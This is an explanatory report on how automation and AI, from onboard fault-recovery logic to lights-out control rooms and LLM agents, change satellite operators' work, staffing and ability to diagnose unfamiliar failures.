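# Satellite operators and AI: changing roles, unfamiliar failures and dependence on experts

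## What do satellite operators do, and what is being automated?

A satellite operator is the person on duty in a control centre who monitors a satellite and sends it commands. The satellite carries a payload, such as a camera or a radio relay, on a platform that supplies power, aims the payload and keeps the equipment at a tolerable temperature. Repair crews almost never visit satellites. The operator learns about the satellite's condition only through telemetry, the measurements it transmits to the ground, and can act on it only by sending telecommands, which are coded instructions.

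*An Automated Tool to Enable the Distributed Operations of Air Force Satellites* (Fox, Fox and colleagues, 2002) describes the traditional work of satellite operators. They take requests for data from end users, fit them to the times when the satellite can serve them, and translate them into commands, for instance to photograph a certain place. *HoneySat* (2025), a paper on decoy satellite systems for studying hackers, divides the work in much the same way. One part is tracking the satellite. The other is writing and scheduling commands, which read out the state of the satellite's systems, set up manoeuvres and payload work, and download the results.

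A satellite in low orbit comes within reach of a given ground station for only minutes at a time, and each such contact is a pass. (A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator and so remains in view all day. Its operators watch continuous telemetry, but they make the same kinds of check.)

### One pass, from the plan to the closing of the link

Fox and colleagues watched operators at the Center for Research Support, a US military control centre in Colorado, and recorded what a pass involves. The operator reads the pass plan up to a day ahead. The plan sets out the work for the pass and may name a procedure to follow if something goes wrong. About thirty minutes before the pass, the operator calls the ground control network, the organisation that receives the telemetry, to open the communication link.

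Once contact began, the operator sent a command, or a short series of them, and waited while a group of readings on the screen showed how the satellite was responding. When it reached the desired state, the operator recorded one or more values, by hand or by printing the screen, for an engineer to review later, and only then sent the next command. Operators typed every command for some satellites, and for others clicked a button that ran a command file, a ready-made sequence from an engineer. They watched throughout for unusual readings. At the end, the operator called the network again to shut down the link, then typed any anomalies into a separate database that had no connection to the system flying the satellite.

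These observations date from 2001, and software has since taken over many of the steps. The steps are still relevant because most of the automation described below replaces one or more of them.

Operators take special care when sending commands, since a wrong one can do real damage. In some Air Force squadrons that used a command line, one person typed the commands while another watched for errors. At the European Space Agency (ESA), the operator must confirm a command before it goes to the satellite, and hazardous functions need an additional authorisation. ESA's *Human dependability* (2010) compares this two-step approach to unlocking a mobile phone before dialling. Designers also build protection into the satellite. The current European standard for operating spacecraft, ECSS (2025), requires that no telecommand cause the loss of the mission if it is executed at the wrong time or in the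 wrong configuration. One way to meet this requirement is to split a critical function into two independent commands, one to arm it and one to fire it.

### Who may decide what

At the Colorado centre, an operator's certification level determined which conditions they could respond to. Within that level, they worked from the pass plan, standard contingency plans and flow charts, and experience of similar anomalies.

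Beyond that point, an engineer decides what to do. Engineers are specialists who work office hours and are on call at night. They diagnose problems the operator could not, and they prepare the sequences that operators run. Operators and engineers together make up the flight control team, which is responsible for flying the mission. The team decides how to use the satellite from week to week and how to recover it after a serious fault.

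The manufacturer makes most of its decisions before launch, such as which units get a backup, which failures to analyse and how the onboard software should react to each. After the handover, it normally advises the organisation that operates the satellite, which keeps the right to send commands.

### Telemetry, limit checks and a failed gyroscope

A typical satellite has thousands of telemetry parameters, far more than a person can read. Software therefore runs limit checks, comparing each measurement with a preset range and raising an alarm when the value is outside it. At the Colorado centre, the screens showed normal values in white, slightly out-of-range values in yellow and badly out-of-range ones in red. Fox and colleagues point out that the colours helped operators find a symptom quickly but did not show its cause. A red value might come from a malfunction in the satellite, a broken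 communication link, an error in the commands or a failure in the ground system.

A satellite that spends most of its orbit out of contact needs onboard checks. Those listed by ECSS include limit checks, expected-value checks (does a switch read "on" when it should be on?) and delta checks (has a value jumped too far between readings?). The results feed the logic for fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR), which detects a fault, locates it and switches to a backup or a safer state. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes conventional FDIR as relying on predefined thresholds, confirmation times and operators' supervision. A confirmation time is how long a reading must stay out of range before the logic reacts, so that one noisy measurement does not set off a chain of switching.

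Suppose a satellite has two gyroscopes (sensors that measure how fast it is turning), one in use and one in reserve. The first one's temperature rises above its limit and stays there for the whole confirmation time. The onboard logic turns that gyroscope off and the spare on, a change the satellite's customers may never notice, and stores a report for the next pass.

The operator now has two duties, which *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty, 2021) sets out in order. The immediate one is to confirm that the switch worked, which here means checking that the spare has power, that its readings make sense and that the satellite still points where it should. The power check comes first because, as ECSS notes, an unpowered gyroscope gives random output, so its readings mean nothing until the operator knows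 that it is on. The standard also requires telemetry to report what autonomous functions have done, and to take a unit's status from direct measurement so that operators need not infer it from side effects.

Once the satellite is safe, the operator has to find out why the switch happened and return the satellite to normal operation. The first gyroscope may have been wearing out, its thermometer may have been faulty, or someone may have set the limit too tight. The cause matters because the satellite has no spare left if the first gyroscope was wearing out, but still has one in the other two cases. ECSS requires that operators on the ground be able to switch back to a unit that onboard monitoring has declared failed.

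If no backup restores the function, the satellite can enter safe mode. Under the ECSS definition, a satellite in safe mode can keep itself safe for much longer than operators on the ground need to react, and they can communicate with it throughout to carry out the recovery. It usually turns its solar panels to the Sun, shuts down the payload and waits. Some satellites have a further fallback, survival mode, in which contact with the ground may be intermittent and recovery becomes extremely complex.

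### The kinds of automation

Software with a human *in* the loop may prepare an action, but a person must approve it before it happens. If the human is *on* the loop, the software acts and a person may intervene. Some of the literature uses "in the loop" more loosely. Heinrich and colleagues, for example, use it wherever people staff a control centre around the clock. The narrower sense is more useful because it makes clear who must act before a command takes effect. Engineers use the term "supervisory control" for the general arrangement in which a person oversees automation and steps in when needed.

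FDIR takes over the least judgement because its reactions are fixed responses to conditions that people foresaw. It is in routine use, and ECSS requires it to deal with every anticipated failure, either by acting on board or by notifying the ground clearly and in time. Operators are on the loop only in a weak sense, since FDIR may have finished responding hours before the next pass. They still control its settings, as the standard requires that the ground be able to change every parameter used for autonomous operation, including alarm thresholds, by telecommand.

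Scripted passes are also routine. The command files at the Colorado centre were an early case. A script can also run on the satellite, as a schedule of time-tagged commands that operators load in advance and the onboard software releases at the set times. People still make all the choices, but they make them before the script runs.

Lights-out operation is also an established practice, in which the ground system runs routine passes with nobody in the control room and staff on call. Software, instead of an operator, judges whether anything on a pass needs a person's attention. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center was flying uncrewed satellites this way by 2002, with far fewer staff hours on console. Its Spacecraft Emergency Response System used the type and severity of an anomaly to identify on-call staff with the right skills, then alerted them and sent them the satellite's status and recent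 history.

An anomaly detector is a statistical or machine-learning program that flags unusual telemetry and can do so even when values are still within their fixed limits. It typically learns from past data what normal looks like. Such programs are partly in service at ESOC, ESA's operations centre in Darmstadt. ESA's *Artificial Intelligence & Operations Innovation Team* lists a Novelty Detection tool and DrMUST, which searches old telemetry for the pattern of a current anomaly. In *Artificial Intelligence for mission operations automation roadmap*, De Canio, Ntagiou and colleagues (2025) report two newer products: a suite for detecting anomalies and forecasting trends, and an assistant that helps to classify incidents. Both were running as beta versions at ESOC and at the German Space Operations Centre. A third product, a search assistant for flight control teams called OCAI, had an adoption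 rate above 50% across ESOC's missions.

Detectors that run on the satellite itself are further from service. Capelli and colleagues trained a neural network on telemetry from the four reaction wheels (motor-driven flywheels that turn the spacecraft) of an ESA Earth-observation mission. The network separated normal data from five kinds of fault almost perfectly, while keeping false alarms below one in a thousand. This work is still research because the faults were synthetic, although the telemetry was real.

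With onboard planning, software starts to choose what the satellite does next. This is already routine for some narrow decisions. For example, Wang (2025) writes in *Space AI* that Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, increasingly relies on automated workflows to assess close approaches and avoid collisions. Planning on the ground is also being automated. De Canio and colleagues report that AI cut the time spent on repetitive planning tasks for ESA's XMM-Newton telescope by a factor of three to seven.

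Companies tested broader onboard decision-making in 2026. According to Military Periscope's *Shield AI and Sedaro Test Artificial Intelligence on NOVI Satellite* (2026), a program called Hivemind executed 189 commands over 24 hours on a satellite in low orbit, managing its imaging, health and pointing. These tasks make up much of an operator's work during a pass, but the trial lasted only one day and the account comes from one of the companies that ran it.

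Two other trials used neural networks to control a satellite's orientation. *LeLaR* (2025) describes a controller that its developers trained entirely in simulation on the ground, then uploaded to the small satellite InnoCube for testing in orbit. The US Air Force Research Laboratory followed in July 2026. AFRL (2026) reports that its network steered a CubeSat, a miniature satellite, within a single orbit and without human intervention. Backup safety systems ran in "shadow mode", which showed how they would have responded to the network. In both trials the neural network mainly replaced other software, because conventional onboard programs already held satellites steady without an operator's input. The change for operators is therefore smaller than AFRL's description suggests, which calls the flight a pivotal shift from AI that manages sensors and payloads to AI that commands the spacecraft.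 Hivemind comes closer to doing the operator's job because it chooses commands.

LLM agents would take over the most judgement. These are large language models with tools, such as telemetry queries and commanding, that can take several steps towards a goal. Campanelli and Hiebl (2025), in *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations*, built one at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and connected it to a NASA simulator for small satellites. In their scenario, a simulated solar panel loses part of its output and the battery voltage falls. After an alert, the operator asks for a diagnosis. The agent checks the telemetry, looks up the relevant procedure, attributes the problem to weak power generation and proposes switching off a non-essential load. The command and the reason for it appear on the operator's screen beside two buttons, "Confirm" and "Reject". The operator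 is a human in the loop in the strict sense, because nothing goes to the simulated satellite until they click "Confirm".

Developers disagree about how long that button should stay. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) presents its language model only as a copilot for now, arguing that spaceflight demands absolute human control and that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. It foresees agents that command repairs directly if models exceed human ability and the question of responsibility is settled. By contrast, *PHOENIX* (2026) adapts to satellite commanding a manufacturing design in which four LLM agents worked out responses to machine-tool alarms without human intervention. Practice in Europe is well behind both proposals. The AI assistants on ESOC's real missions find and correlate information for the flight control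 team, while DLR's agent can send commands but has sent them only to a simulator.

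## How much routine work has automation removed, and what is left?

### Control rooms before and after

The clearest early figures come from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where the Spacecraft Emergency Response System (SERS) supported lights-out operation. Fox and colleagues report that before SERS, a typical control centre had two or three operators on duty around the clock, seven days a week. A mission using SERS generally needed one operator, on weekday shifts only. They estimate that this saved each mission 15,000 to 25,000 operator hours a year, worth about $1 million.

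The $1 million saving is plausible given the reduction in staffing. A year has 8,760 hours, so staffing two posts around the clock takes 17,520 hours and staffing three takes 26,280. One person on a forty-hour week works about 2,080 hours a year, which leaves a saving of about 15,440 to 24,200 hours. That works out to between $41 and $65 per hour saved, a believable cost for a trained employee with overheads. The control room went from the equivalent of between eight and thirteen full-time operators to one.

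The fit is close enough to suggest that Fox and colleagues calculated the saving from shift patterns, not timesheets. They also had a stake in the result, because their company's staff had developed SERS and they were proposing a similar system to the Air Force. The figure covers only time in the control centre, so it leaves out the hours that on-call staff spent answering alerts elsewhere and the labour of building and maintaining SERS. SERS may not account for all of the change, since an earlier paper, *The Spacecraft Emergency Response System (SERS) for Autonomous Mission Operations*, presents the move from round-the-clock to weekday staffing as a general trend at the time.

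The first missions to give up round-the-clock staffing also had less to lose. According to eWeek's *Lotus In Space*, a trade-press account of SERS, all of them had already stopped delivering their primary data, and NASA had never planned a new mission around an 8-to-5 schedule. Early rules were cautious too. For the IMAGE satellite, which studied the Earth's magnetic environment, NASA's *SMOC Lights-Out Operations Requirements* had software send non-critical commands at pre-arranged times and page the control team when it detected a hazardous condition.

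*Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, by Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, gives a more detailed account of working hours, though from outside satellite operations. It describes ground tests of life-support equipment at NASA's Johnson Space Center between 1997 and 2002. In the first test, software moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between a chamber where four people lived for 91 days and another where wheat grew. Earlier tests had needed two eight-hour shifts a day at the console. This one typically needed six to eight hours a week, plus six hours each time staff incinerated the crew's waste and three for each planting and harvest.

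Counting those extras lowers the cut in working hours from more than 90% to a little over 80%. Two eight-hour shifts a day come to 112 hours a week, and without the extras the work would take six to eight. But for parts of the test staff also burned waste every four days, which adds about ten hours a week, and planting and harvesting add roughly one more. The total is then 18 to 20 hours, more than half of it spent on these special tasks.

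The best recent comparison for satellites comes from the POES fleet, three ageing American weather satellites that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) handed to commercial contractors in November 2023. Ritsko, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), who belong to the contractors' team and NOAA, describe the change in *Lessons Learned*. NOAA had staffed its control room around the clock, with at least one person dedicated to each contact. Once the new software had proved reliable, the contractors cut staffed hours from 168 to 60 a week, working from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays and otherwise checking the satellites about every eight hours. By March 2025 the team had supported more than 23,000 passes, 98% of them successfully.

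The contractors had hoped to use even fewer people. They bid on the basis that two senior engineers would operate the satellites on top of their full-time jobs, but soon judged this unworkable. They hired two dedicated operators instead, then found that they needed a third to cover sickness and holidays.

Automation accounted for only part of the saving. NOAA had also removed some of the work by reclassifying the fleet as a "best-effort" mission. It warned data users that it would no longer recover lost data, and it relaxed its expectations for responding to anomalies that did not threaten the satellites. An engineer reduced the work further by suggesting that operators load five days of commands twice a week instead of thirty hours' worth every day. The satellites had always had room for the longer schedule, but NOAA had been unwilling to experiment while it still depended on them. Parsons,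 the lead contractor, puts the price of the whole service at about $4.4 million a year, but without NOAA's earlier costs for comparison, that figure does not show how much was saved.

Lights-out operation has since spread to new satellites during their main missions. Germany's Heinrich Hertz communications satellite, launched in July 2023, runs fully automatically outside office hours (Böcker, Biggins and Schmeing, *Lights-Out*, 2025). Software sends commands from a prepared schedule and monitors the satellite and the ground equipment.

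### Workloads that no control room could staff

In the cases above, the amount of work stayed about the same or shrank. Elsewhere it is growing so fast that the number of posts removed is the wrong measure of how much routine work automation has taken over.

Kongsberg Satellite Services (KSAT), a Norwegian company, runs ground stations for other organisations' satellites. Its staff look after the communication link and usually leave the satellite to the customer. Wegener (2025), in *From 1 to 10 million yearly satellite connections*, reports that KSAT handled over one million contacts a year two years earlier and over three million in 2024, and that it expected more than four million in 2025. Until recently, network operators checked each contact largely by hand. They watched the telemetry stream, compared the link's settings with the expected ones and wrote down anything odd.

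KSAT's four million contacts a year work out to a new one about every eight seconds. If each lasts ten minutes, about 76 are in progress at any moment. If one person watched each contact, KSAT would need more than 300 full-time employees for that task alone. Its target for 2030 is ten million contacts a year.

KSAT has reorganised its support staff accordingly, moving each line one step further from the individual contact. The first line, the service desk, used to do monitoring and now manages incidents, which means restoring disrupted services. The second line used to resolve incidents and now concentrates on problems, the underlying causes of recurring incidents. The third line, the most specialised engineers, is supposed to make incidents rarer. Wegener describes redefining roles and retraining staff as significant challenges, and says that the operations centres' duties had begun to outgrow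 both their displays and their personnel.

Starlink is the extreme case. SpaceX (2026) reported to the US communications regulator that from December 2025 to May 2026 its first-generation satellites made 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres and its second generation made 142,015, or about 1,140 a day in total. A satellite moves when the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, whereas the usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000. If a person spent an hour on each manoeuvre, SpaceX would need over 140 eight-hour shifts every day. No company would have hired that many analysts to guard against such small risks. Automation made the cautious threshold practical, so at Starlink it mostly does work that people never did.

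SpaceX reported 144,404 collision-avoidance manoeuvres in the half-year to May 2025, 148,696 in the next and 207,152 in the latest. But de Selding, in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, points out that the company had also lowered its threshold for manoeuvring, so it is difficult to infer how much more crowded the orbits have become. In its 2026 prospectus for investors, SpaceX claims over 1,000 automated avoidance manoeuvres a day in 2025, while the two regulatory reports covering nearly all of that year give an average of about 800. The reports count only manoeuvres that used propulsion, which may explain the gap.

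The number of staff per satellite would be a more useful measure, but there is no reliable figure for Starlink. SpaceX's prospectus gives a fleet size of about 9,600 satellites, and its regulatory report gives the number of manoeuvres, failures and re-entries, but not the number of employees.

Among the smaller missions, POES had three operators for three satellites, and a mission using SERS had one operator. Neither figure can be scaled up to a large fleet, because a team needs enough people to cover leave, however few satellites it has. The POES team would probably have needed three operators even for one satellite. Organisations can cover more satellites with the same minimum staff by sharing people. *The Virtualized Multi-Mission Operations Center (vMMOC)* (Bomhardt, 2025) describes Goddard's aim to do this with common tools and a shared staffing model.

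Any such ratio also depends on which workers it includes. The three POES operators relied on spacecraft engineers under another contract, system administrators and, for most of the antennas, KSAT's staff in Norway.

### The work that is left

Some of the operator's work has moved to the customer. On Heinrich Hertz, outside users book pre-defined experiments through a web portal and can reconfigure the payload at less than a minute's notice with nobody in the control centre. Tohoku University in Japan has built a cloud system with a similar purpose. The developers' paper, *Report on Earth Observation Missions and Ground Station Management* (2026), calls manual planning time-consuming and prone to error. Their system generates commands automatically, and people from outside the space sector can use it.

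What stays with the operating organisation falls under four headings: supervising, handling exceptions, maintaining the automation and answering for decisions.

**Supervising** now means checking the software at intervals. In a second test at Johnson, software ran a water-recovery plant for a year. One engineer was responsible each week and checked the plant remotely three or four times a day, including weekends. POES satellites enter safe mode if they receive no command for twelve hours, so operators checked every eight hours. If the software had failed to send a command, an operator still had time to restart it or send the command by hand on one of the next orbits.

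Between checks, supervisors depend on alerts, which also create work. The POES software sent text messages, and Ritsko and colleagues found that these could overwhelm people so much that they ignored them. On-call engineers tended to look at the messages only when somebody escalated a problem. An operator still had to review each alert, and someone with enough experience and authority had to decide whether a problem could wait until Monday.

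**Exceptions** are a small share of passes, but they still occur often. With a 98% success rate, about 460 of 23,000 passes failed, or nearly one a day.

Starlink's record is far better. In six months, its satellites failed to reduce the collision risk as intended 22 times, or once for every 9,400 manoeuvres. SpaceX attributes all 22 failures to problems with information from outside the company. In 19 of them, predictions of the other object's path were missing, late or too inconsistent to act on. In the other three, an outage of Space-Track, the US military's website for sharing orbital data, delayed the warning. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible, because even software that handles its own satellites well depends on data that other organisations publish. Getting those organisations to publish better data is still a job for people.

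SpaceX also coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the period. When another company's satellite crosses Starlink's orbits, the two companies usually agree that the other company is responsible for moving its satellite early on, while SpaceX can move its own nearer the time of the encounter. This way, they do not have to confer each time one of them moves a satellite.

A common approach is to let software handle well-known faults and pass ambiguous ones to people. At KSAT, automation resolves known issues and operators take the complex ones. Heinrich Hertz allows the same division because its operators can configure whether a condition triggers an automatic flight procedure or an emergency notification. The argument for this division is that people can respond creatively to novel situations and computers cannot, as Fox and colleagues wrote in 2002. LLM agents like those DLR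 has tested now make the claim about computers doubtful.

The proposal's weak point is that somebody must decide in advance which symptoms count as well known, and during a fault the software has only the symptoms to go on. In the gyroscope example from the previous section, a worn bearing and a faulty thermometer can produce the same high reading. A program that classifies this reading as an overheating gyroscope and switches to the spare will treat both faults as familiar and call nobody. The cases that do reach a person are fewer and on average harder than before, and that person has had less recent practice. Schreckenghost and colleagues warned that their own software could cause engineers to lose their skill at responding to anomalies.

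**Maintaining the automation** is the part that staffing claims most easily overlook. At Johnson, the interventions that remained were these:

- calibrating sensors, and telling the software to disregard them meanwhile;
- starting the incinerator's software and reconfiguring its data connections before each burn;
- copying data logs to a central computer three times a week;
- retuning the control strategies, which meant suspending the automation and entering commands by hand;
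- dealing with failed computers, slow networks and faults in data collection;
- dealing with biological surprises, such as microbes that clogged the water processor and wheat that died after its nutrients leached away.

Only the last item is mainly about air and water. The rest concern the sensors, computers and programs that were doing the engineers' former job. The POES team had similar work. Administrators restarted servers every business day and reserved four hours each Wednesday for updates, during which the satellites went without some of their usual contacts. Software fixes became so frequent that the team created a new post to coordinate them.

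**Responsibility for decisions** stays with people even where software could make them. ESA's small planet-hunting telescope CHEOPS is highly automated to keep staffing down, and a consortium runs it day to day. *The CHEOPS mission* (2020) reports that ESA nevertheless remains directly involved in critical decisions, including collision avoidance and the final removal from orbit. Starlink's satellites make collision-avoidance decisions more than a thousand times a day. An agency with one telescope can convene people for each close approach, and it has more to lose from a bad manoeuvre than a company with 9,600 satellites.

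Human approval is a weak safeguard if the approver cannot see the whole system. After a close call with its ice-measuring satellite ICESat-2, NASA found that nobody at the meeting held to authorise the commands had noticed an operator's error. It recommended that the operations team be responsible for the spacecraft's health and have a broad enough view of the system to fulfil that responsibility.

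### Are staff freed for better work?

Developers usually promise that automation will free people for more demanding tasks. Fox and colleagues expected lights-out operation to free crews for planning and resolving anomalies, and Wegener writes that KSAT's skilled teams can now focus on "higher-value work". Neither measured whether this happened. The results in Wegener's paper, including an 80% cut in response time, come from scenarios about imaginary customers in 2030.

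The savings claimed for SERS are evidence against the promise that automation frees operators for more interesting work, because a mission cannot save an operator's wages and also have that operator do more planning. If it spends $1 million less each year, then between seven and twelve full-time posts have gone from its payroll, whatever the people in them went on to do. The remaining operator may have more interesting work, but that benefits only one person out of a dozen. KSAT, by contrast, is growing, and can automate without dismissing anybody because it would otherwise have had to hire hundreds of people. Its staff may well have moved to harder problems, but showing that would take a record of how the same people spent their hours before and after automation.

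Automation freed up engineers' time at Johnson, and the plan was for them to spend most of it on activities unrelated to controlling the equipment. This benefits the employer but does not give the equipment more attention from experts.

The evidence from POES is the most specific, and it is mixed. NOAA's former operators, who were unionised civil servants, kept their jobs and moved to other missions. The three people who replaced them took over building the command schedules that the satellites store on board, which specialists had done before. They also tracked down faults that were hurting performance, and Ritsko and colleagues rank this work among the biggest causes of the improvement in results. For these three, the job became more skilled, at least by their employers' account. All three also used the flexibility of the new shifts to study for degrees, a benefit that no developer had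 advertised.

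## Why can an unfamiliar failure become harder to diagnose?

Diagnosing a failure means working back from a symptom to its cause. A symptom usually has several possible causes, so the operator or engineer needs observations that distinguish between them. But on a satellite, software may have changed the equipment's state before anyone sees the telemetry.

### A falling battery voltage

Suppose a small satellite in low orbit contacts its ground station, and its battery voltage is lower than it was at the same point in earlier orbits. (The point in the orbit matters because the voltage normally falls in the Earth's shadow and recovers in sunlight.) The voltage is still within its allowed range, so no limit check has raised an alarm.

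In DLR's simulator, a similar symptom came from a damaged solar panel. The operator of a real satellite has more possibilities to consider.

| Possible cause | Example | Observation that would rule it out, or nearly |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the power system | A solar panel has lost output, a heater is stuck on, or a battery cell is failing | A second, independent sensor shows a normal voltage |
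| Faulty sensor | The voltage sensor reads low | The second sensor shows the same drop |
| Bad link | Noise corrupts the data, or the screen shows an old value | The data pass their error checks and carry current time stamps |
| Ground-system fault | After an update, the software converts the raw reading into volts wrongly | A separate system gets the same voltage from the same raw reading |
| Wrong command | Somebody left the payload on after the last pass | The satellite's record of executed commands matches the plan |
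| Action by the automation | FDIR has switched to a backup unit that draws more power | The onboard log shows no automatic action, and every unit is in its planned state |
| Attack | An intruder sends commands or alters what the screen shows | Every executed command matches an authorised one, in records the intruder could not reach |

If the drop is real and the fault is in the power system, two more measurements narrow it down. A low charging current in sunlight points to the panels, and unusually high consumption points to a heater or another load. If both are normal, the battery itself is probably at fault.

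An attack is the hardest cause to rule out, because an intruder inside the ground system could falsify the screens and logs that the operator would check. Poole, Bettinger and Reith (2021) warn in *Shifting Satellite Control Paradigms* that rented ground stations and cloud-based control centres give attackers new ways in.

One of these causes can also trigger another. A wrong command might turn the solar panels slightly away from the Sun, and FDIR might respond to the loss of power by switching to a backup unit. If an operator finds the switch and only reverses it, the panels will still be misaligned.

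Bayes' rule measures how much a test helps. The odds between two causes after the test equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more probable the result is under the first cause than under the second. In an invented example, an operator thinks a weak panel is twice as likely as a stuck heater. A low charging current would appear 90% of the time with a weak panel and 10% of the time with a stuck heater, so seeing it multiplies the odds by nine, from 2:1 to 18:1. A result equally probable under both causes would not change the odds, however carefully the operator measured it.

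When a failure is unfamiliar, the true cause may be missing from the list because nobody has thought of it. Under the same rule, leaving it off amounts to giving it odds of zero, which no test result can raise by multiplication. The tests only shift belief among the wrong candidates, and one of these can end up looking almost certain.

Short passes limit which tests the operator can run. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, and each pass over a ground station may last ten minutes. If the pass falls in the Earth's shadow, the charging current is zero whether or not the solar panels work. The satellite can record data in sunlight and send them later, but limited storage and link capacity restrict how many measurements it keeps and how often it takes them. A heater that comes on for twenty seconds may not show up in data sampled once a minute.

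Other tests require a command, such as turning off the suspected heater and watching whether the voltage recovers over the next orbit. Three of these in a row take more than four hours even if the satellite passes a ground station on every orbit, and the battery may be draining meanwhile. The cautious response is to switch off everything inessential at once. This protects the satellite but makes the cause harder to identify, because if the voltage recovers after five units go off, any of the five could have been responsible. The same is true when FDIR puts a satellite into safe mode. Poole and colleagues note that onboard systems can correct faults much faster than people on the ground, who have to wait for data, analyse them and review their commands. But if the onboard system acts first, the team may never observe the satellite in the state in which it failed.

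### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument that automation makes hard cases harder comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify, and the operator keeps the ones they could not work out how to automate.
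2. These include dealing with abnormal conditions. When a person has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so the situation calls for unusual actions and for more skill than an ordinary day does.
3. That skill depends on use. People retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practical exercises does not produce the same understanding.
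4. Automation removes the everyday work in which operators used to act on the process and see the results.

Operators of an automated plant are therefore less prepared for hard cases than people who ran it by hand, even though they are employed to handle those cases. Bainbridge also concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators intervene so rarely. Calling a more senior person does not by itself solve the problem, since that person's knowledge also fades without use.

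The first two premises fit satellites well. FDIR has to cover every anticipated failure, so a failure without a prepared response was probably unforeseen.

Other parts of Bainbridge's argument apply less well to satellites. She worried about manual control skills, such as moving a process to a new level without making it oscillate, but satellite operators do not normally steer by hand. She was also most pessimistic about people under time pressure. She thought they could be impressive problem solvers when they had time, and she recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Safe mode is close to such a shutdown and gives the team time to think, so her argument applies most strongly when a satellite cannot reach safe mode or when the fault keeps draining the battery even after it does.

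Her argument combines several ways in which people can get worse at diagnosis. They operate over periods from minutes to years, and researchers have tested some far more than others.

### Lost practice

Knowledge that people do not use fades over months and years. Schreckenghost and colleagues worried this would happen to the engineers at Johnson. The Aerospace Corporation's *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020), a slide deck for ground-system designers, also lists operator de-skilling as a disadvantage of automation. Neither source includes measurements of the effect in satellite control.

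A loss of skill can stay hidden for a long time. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A satellite team whose senior members learned the work before automation could likewise seem secure until those people leave.

Operators lose less practice when things still go wrong often. The three POES operators had nearly one failed pass a day between them, or more than a hundred a year each. Bainbridge acknowledges that people who deal with frequent alarms gain experience during normal work. An ageing, troublesome fleet may therefore keep its operators in better practice than a new, reliable one, though dealing with failed passes won't necessarily teach them much about batteries.

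Experiments on automation provide little evidence about how operators lose skill over the years, because a typical experiment ends within a day and its participants don't have years of skill to lose. These experiments can measure whether participants lose track of the situation.

### Lost situation awareness

An engineer who knows a satellite thoroughly may still not know what it is doing at a given moment. Bainbridge observed that manual operators sometimes came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they formed predictions and decisions about the process, which are more useful in a crisis than raw readings. An engineer on call for a lights-out mission has to form these from scratch after the alert arrives, and a ten-minute pass is shorter than the time those operators took.

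Researchers call the resulting difficulty the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it by automating a navigation task with an expert system, which makes recommendations from stored rules, and then making the system fail. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended on how much control participants had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely explanation was that participants had shifted from working out the answer to passively receiving it.

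Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later pooled 18 experiments of this kind in a meta-analysis published in 2014, which they defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the software did more of a given step or took over later steps, in the order of collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, from −1 to +1, between the degree of automation and people's performance.

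When the automation worked, more automation was associated with better performance (an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments). When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, more automation was associated with worse performance (−0.34 across nine experiments). More automation was also associated with lower situation awareness (−0.29 across 11 experiments). The group named this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

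Performance after a breakdown seemed to suffer most when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, where the correlation was −0.90. For satellites, that is the step from an anomaly detector to an agent that proposes commands. But the correlation appears to rest on only two experiments, because most of those that covered this step did not measure performance after a breakdown. Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments.

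Professionals may behave differently. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) tested licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. As the degree of automation increased, the crews' situation awareness improved and they handled failures no worse.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, while the automation, a computerised system for running procedures, kept working. The awareness measure covered which readings were important but not their current values. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, and the crews' own ratings were consistent with the lumberjack effect.

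These are reasonable criticisms of a test of the lumberjack effect, but the valve fault is partly an advantage when applying the experiment to satellite diagnosis. A failing battery is also a fault in the equipment being controlled, and the software monitoring it is usually still working when the operator starts to look for the cause. The battery example is therefore closer to the nuclear crews' situation than to a laboratory task in which the automation vanishes and people must do its job. The laboratory results matter more when the software itself has stopped or gone wrong, for instance if the program that builds command schedules crashes and somebody has to write one by hand.

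More recent work has not settled the disagreement. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students manage simulated air traffic. The software highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude for half of the students, and resolved the conflicts itself for the other half. In both groups the software missed six of thirty conflicts, and the students whose software only highlighted aircraft dealt with the missed ones faster. This supports the lumberjack effect, but the participants were again students, and the software was far less reliable than an operations centre would accept.

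A later meta-analysis of 87 studies from 2000 to 2024, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), reports a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. This strengthens the case that awareness matters, but it does not show how much automation reduces awareness.

### Lapses of attention

Even an operator who is on duty and well informed may stop paying attention. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which highly motivated people could effectively monitor a display for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

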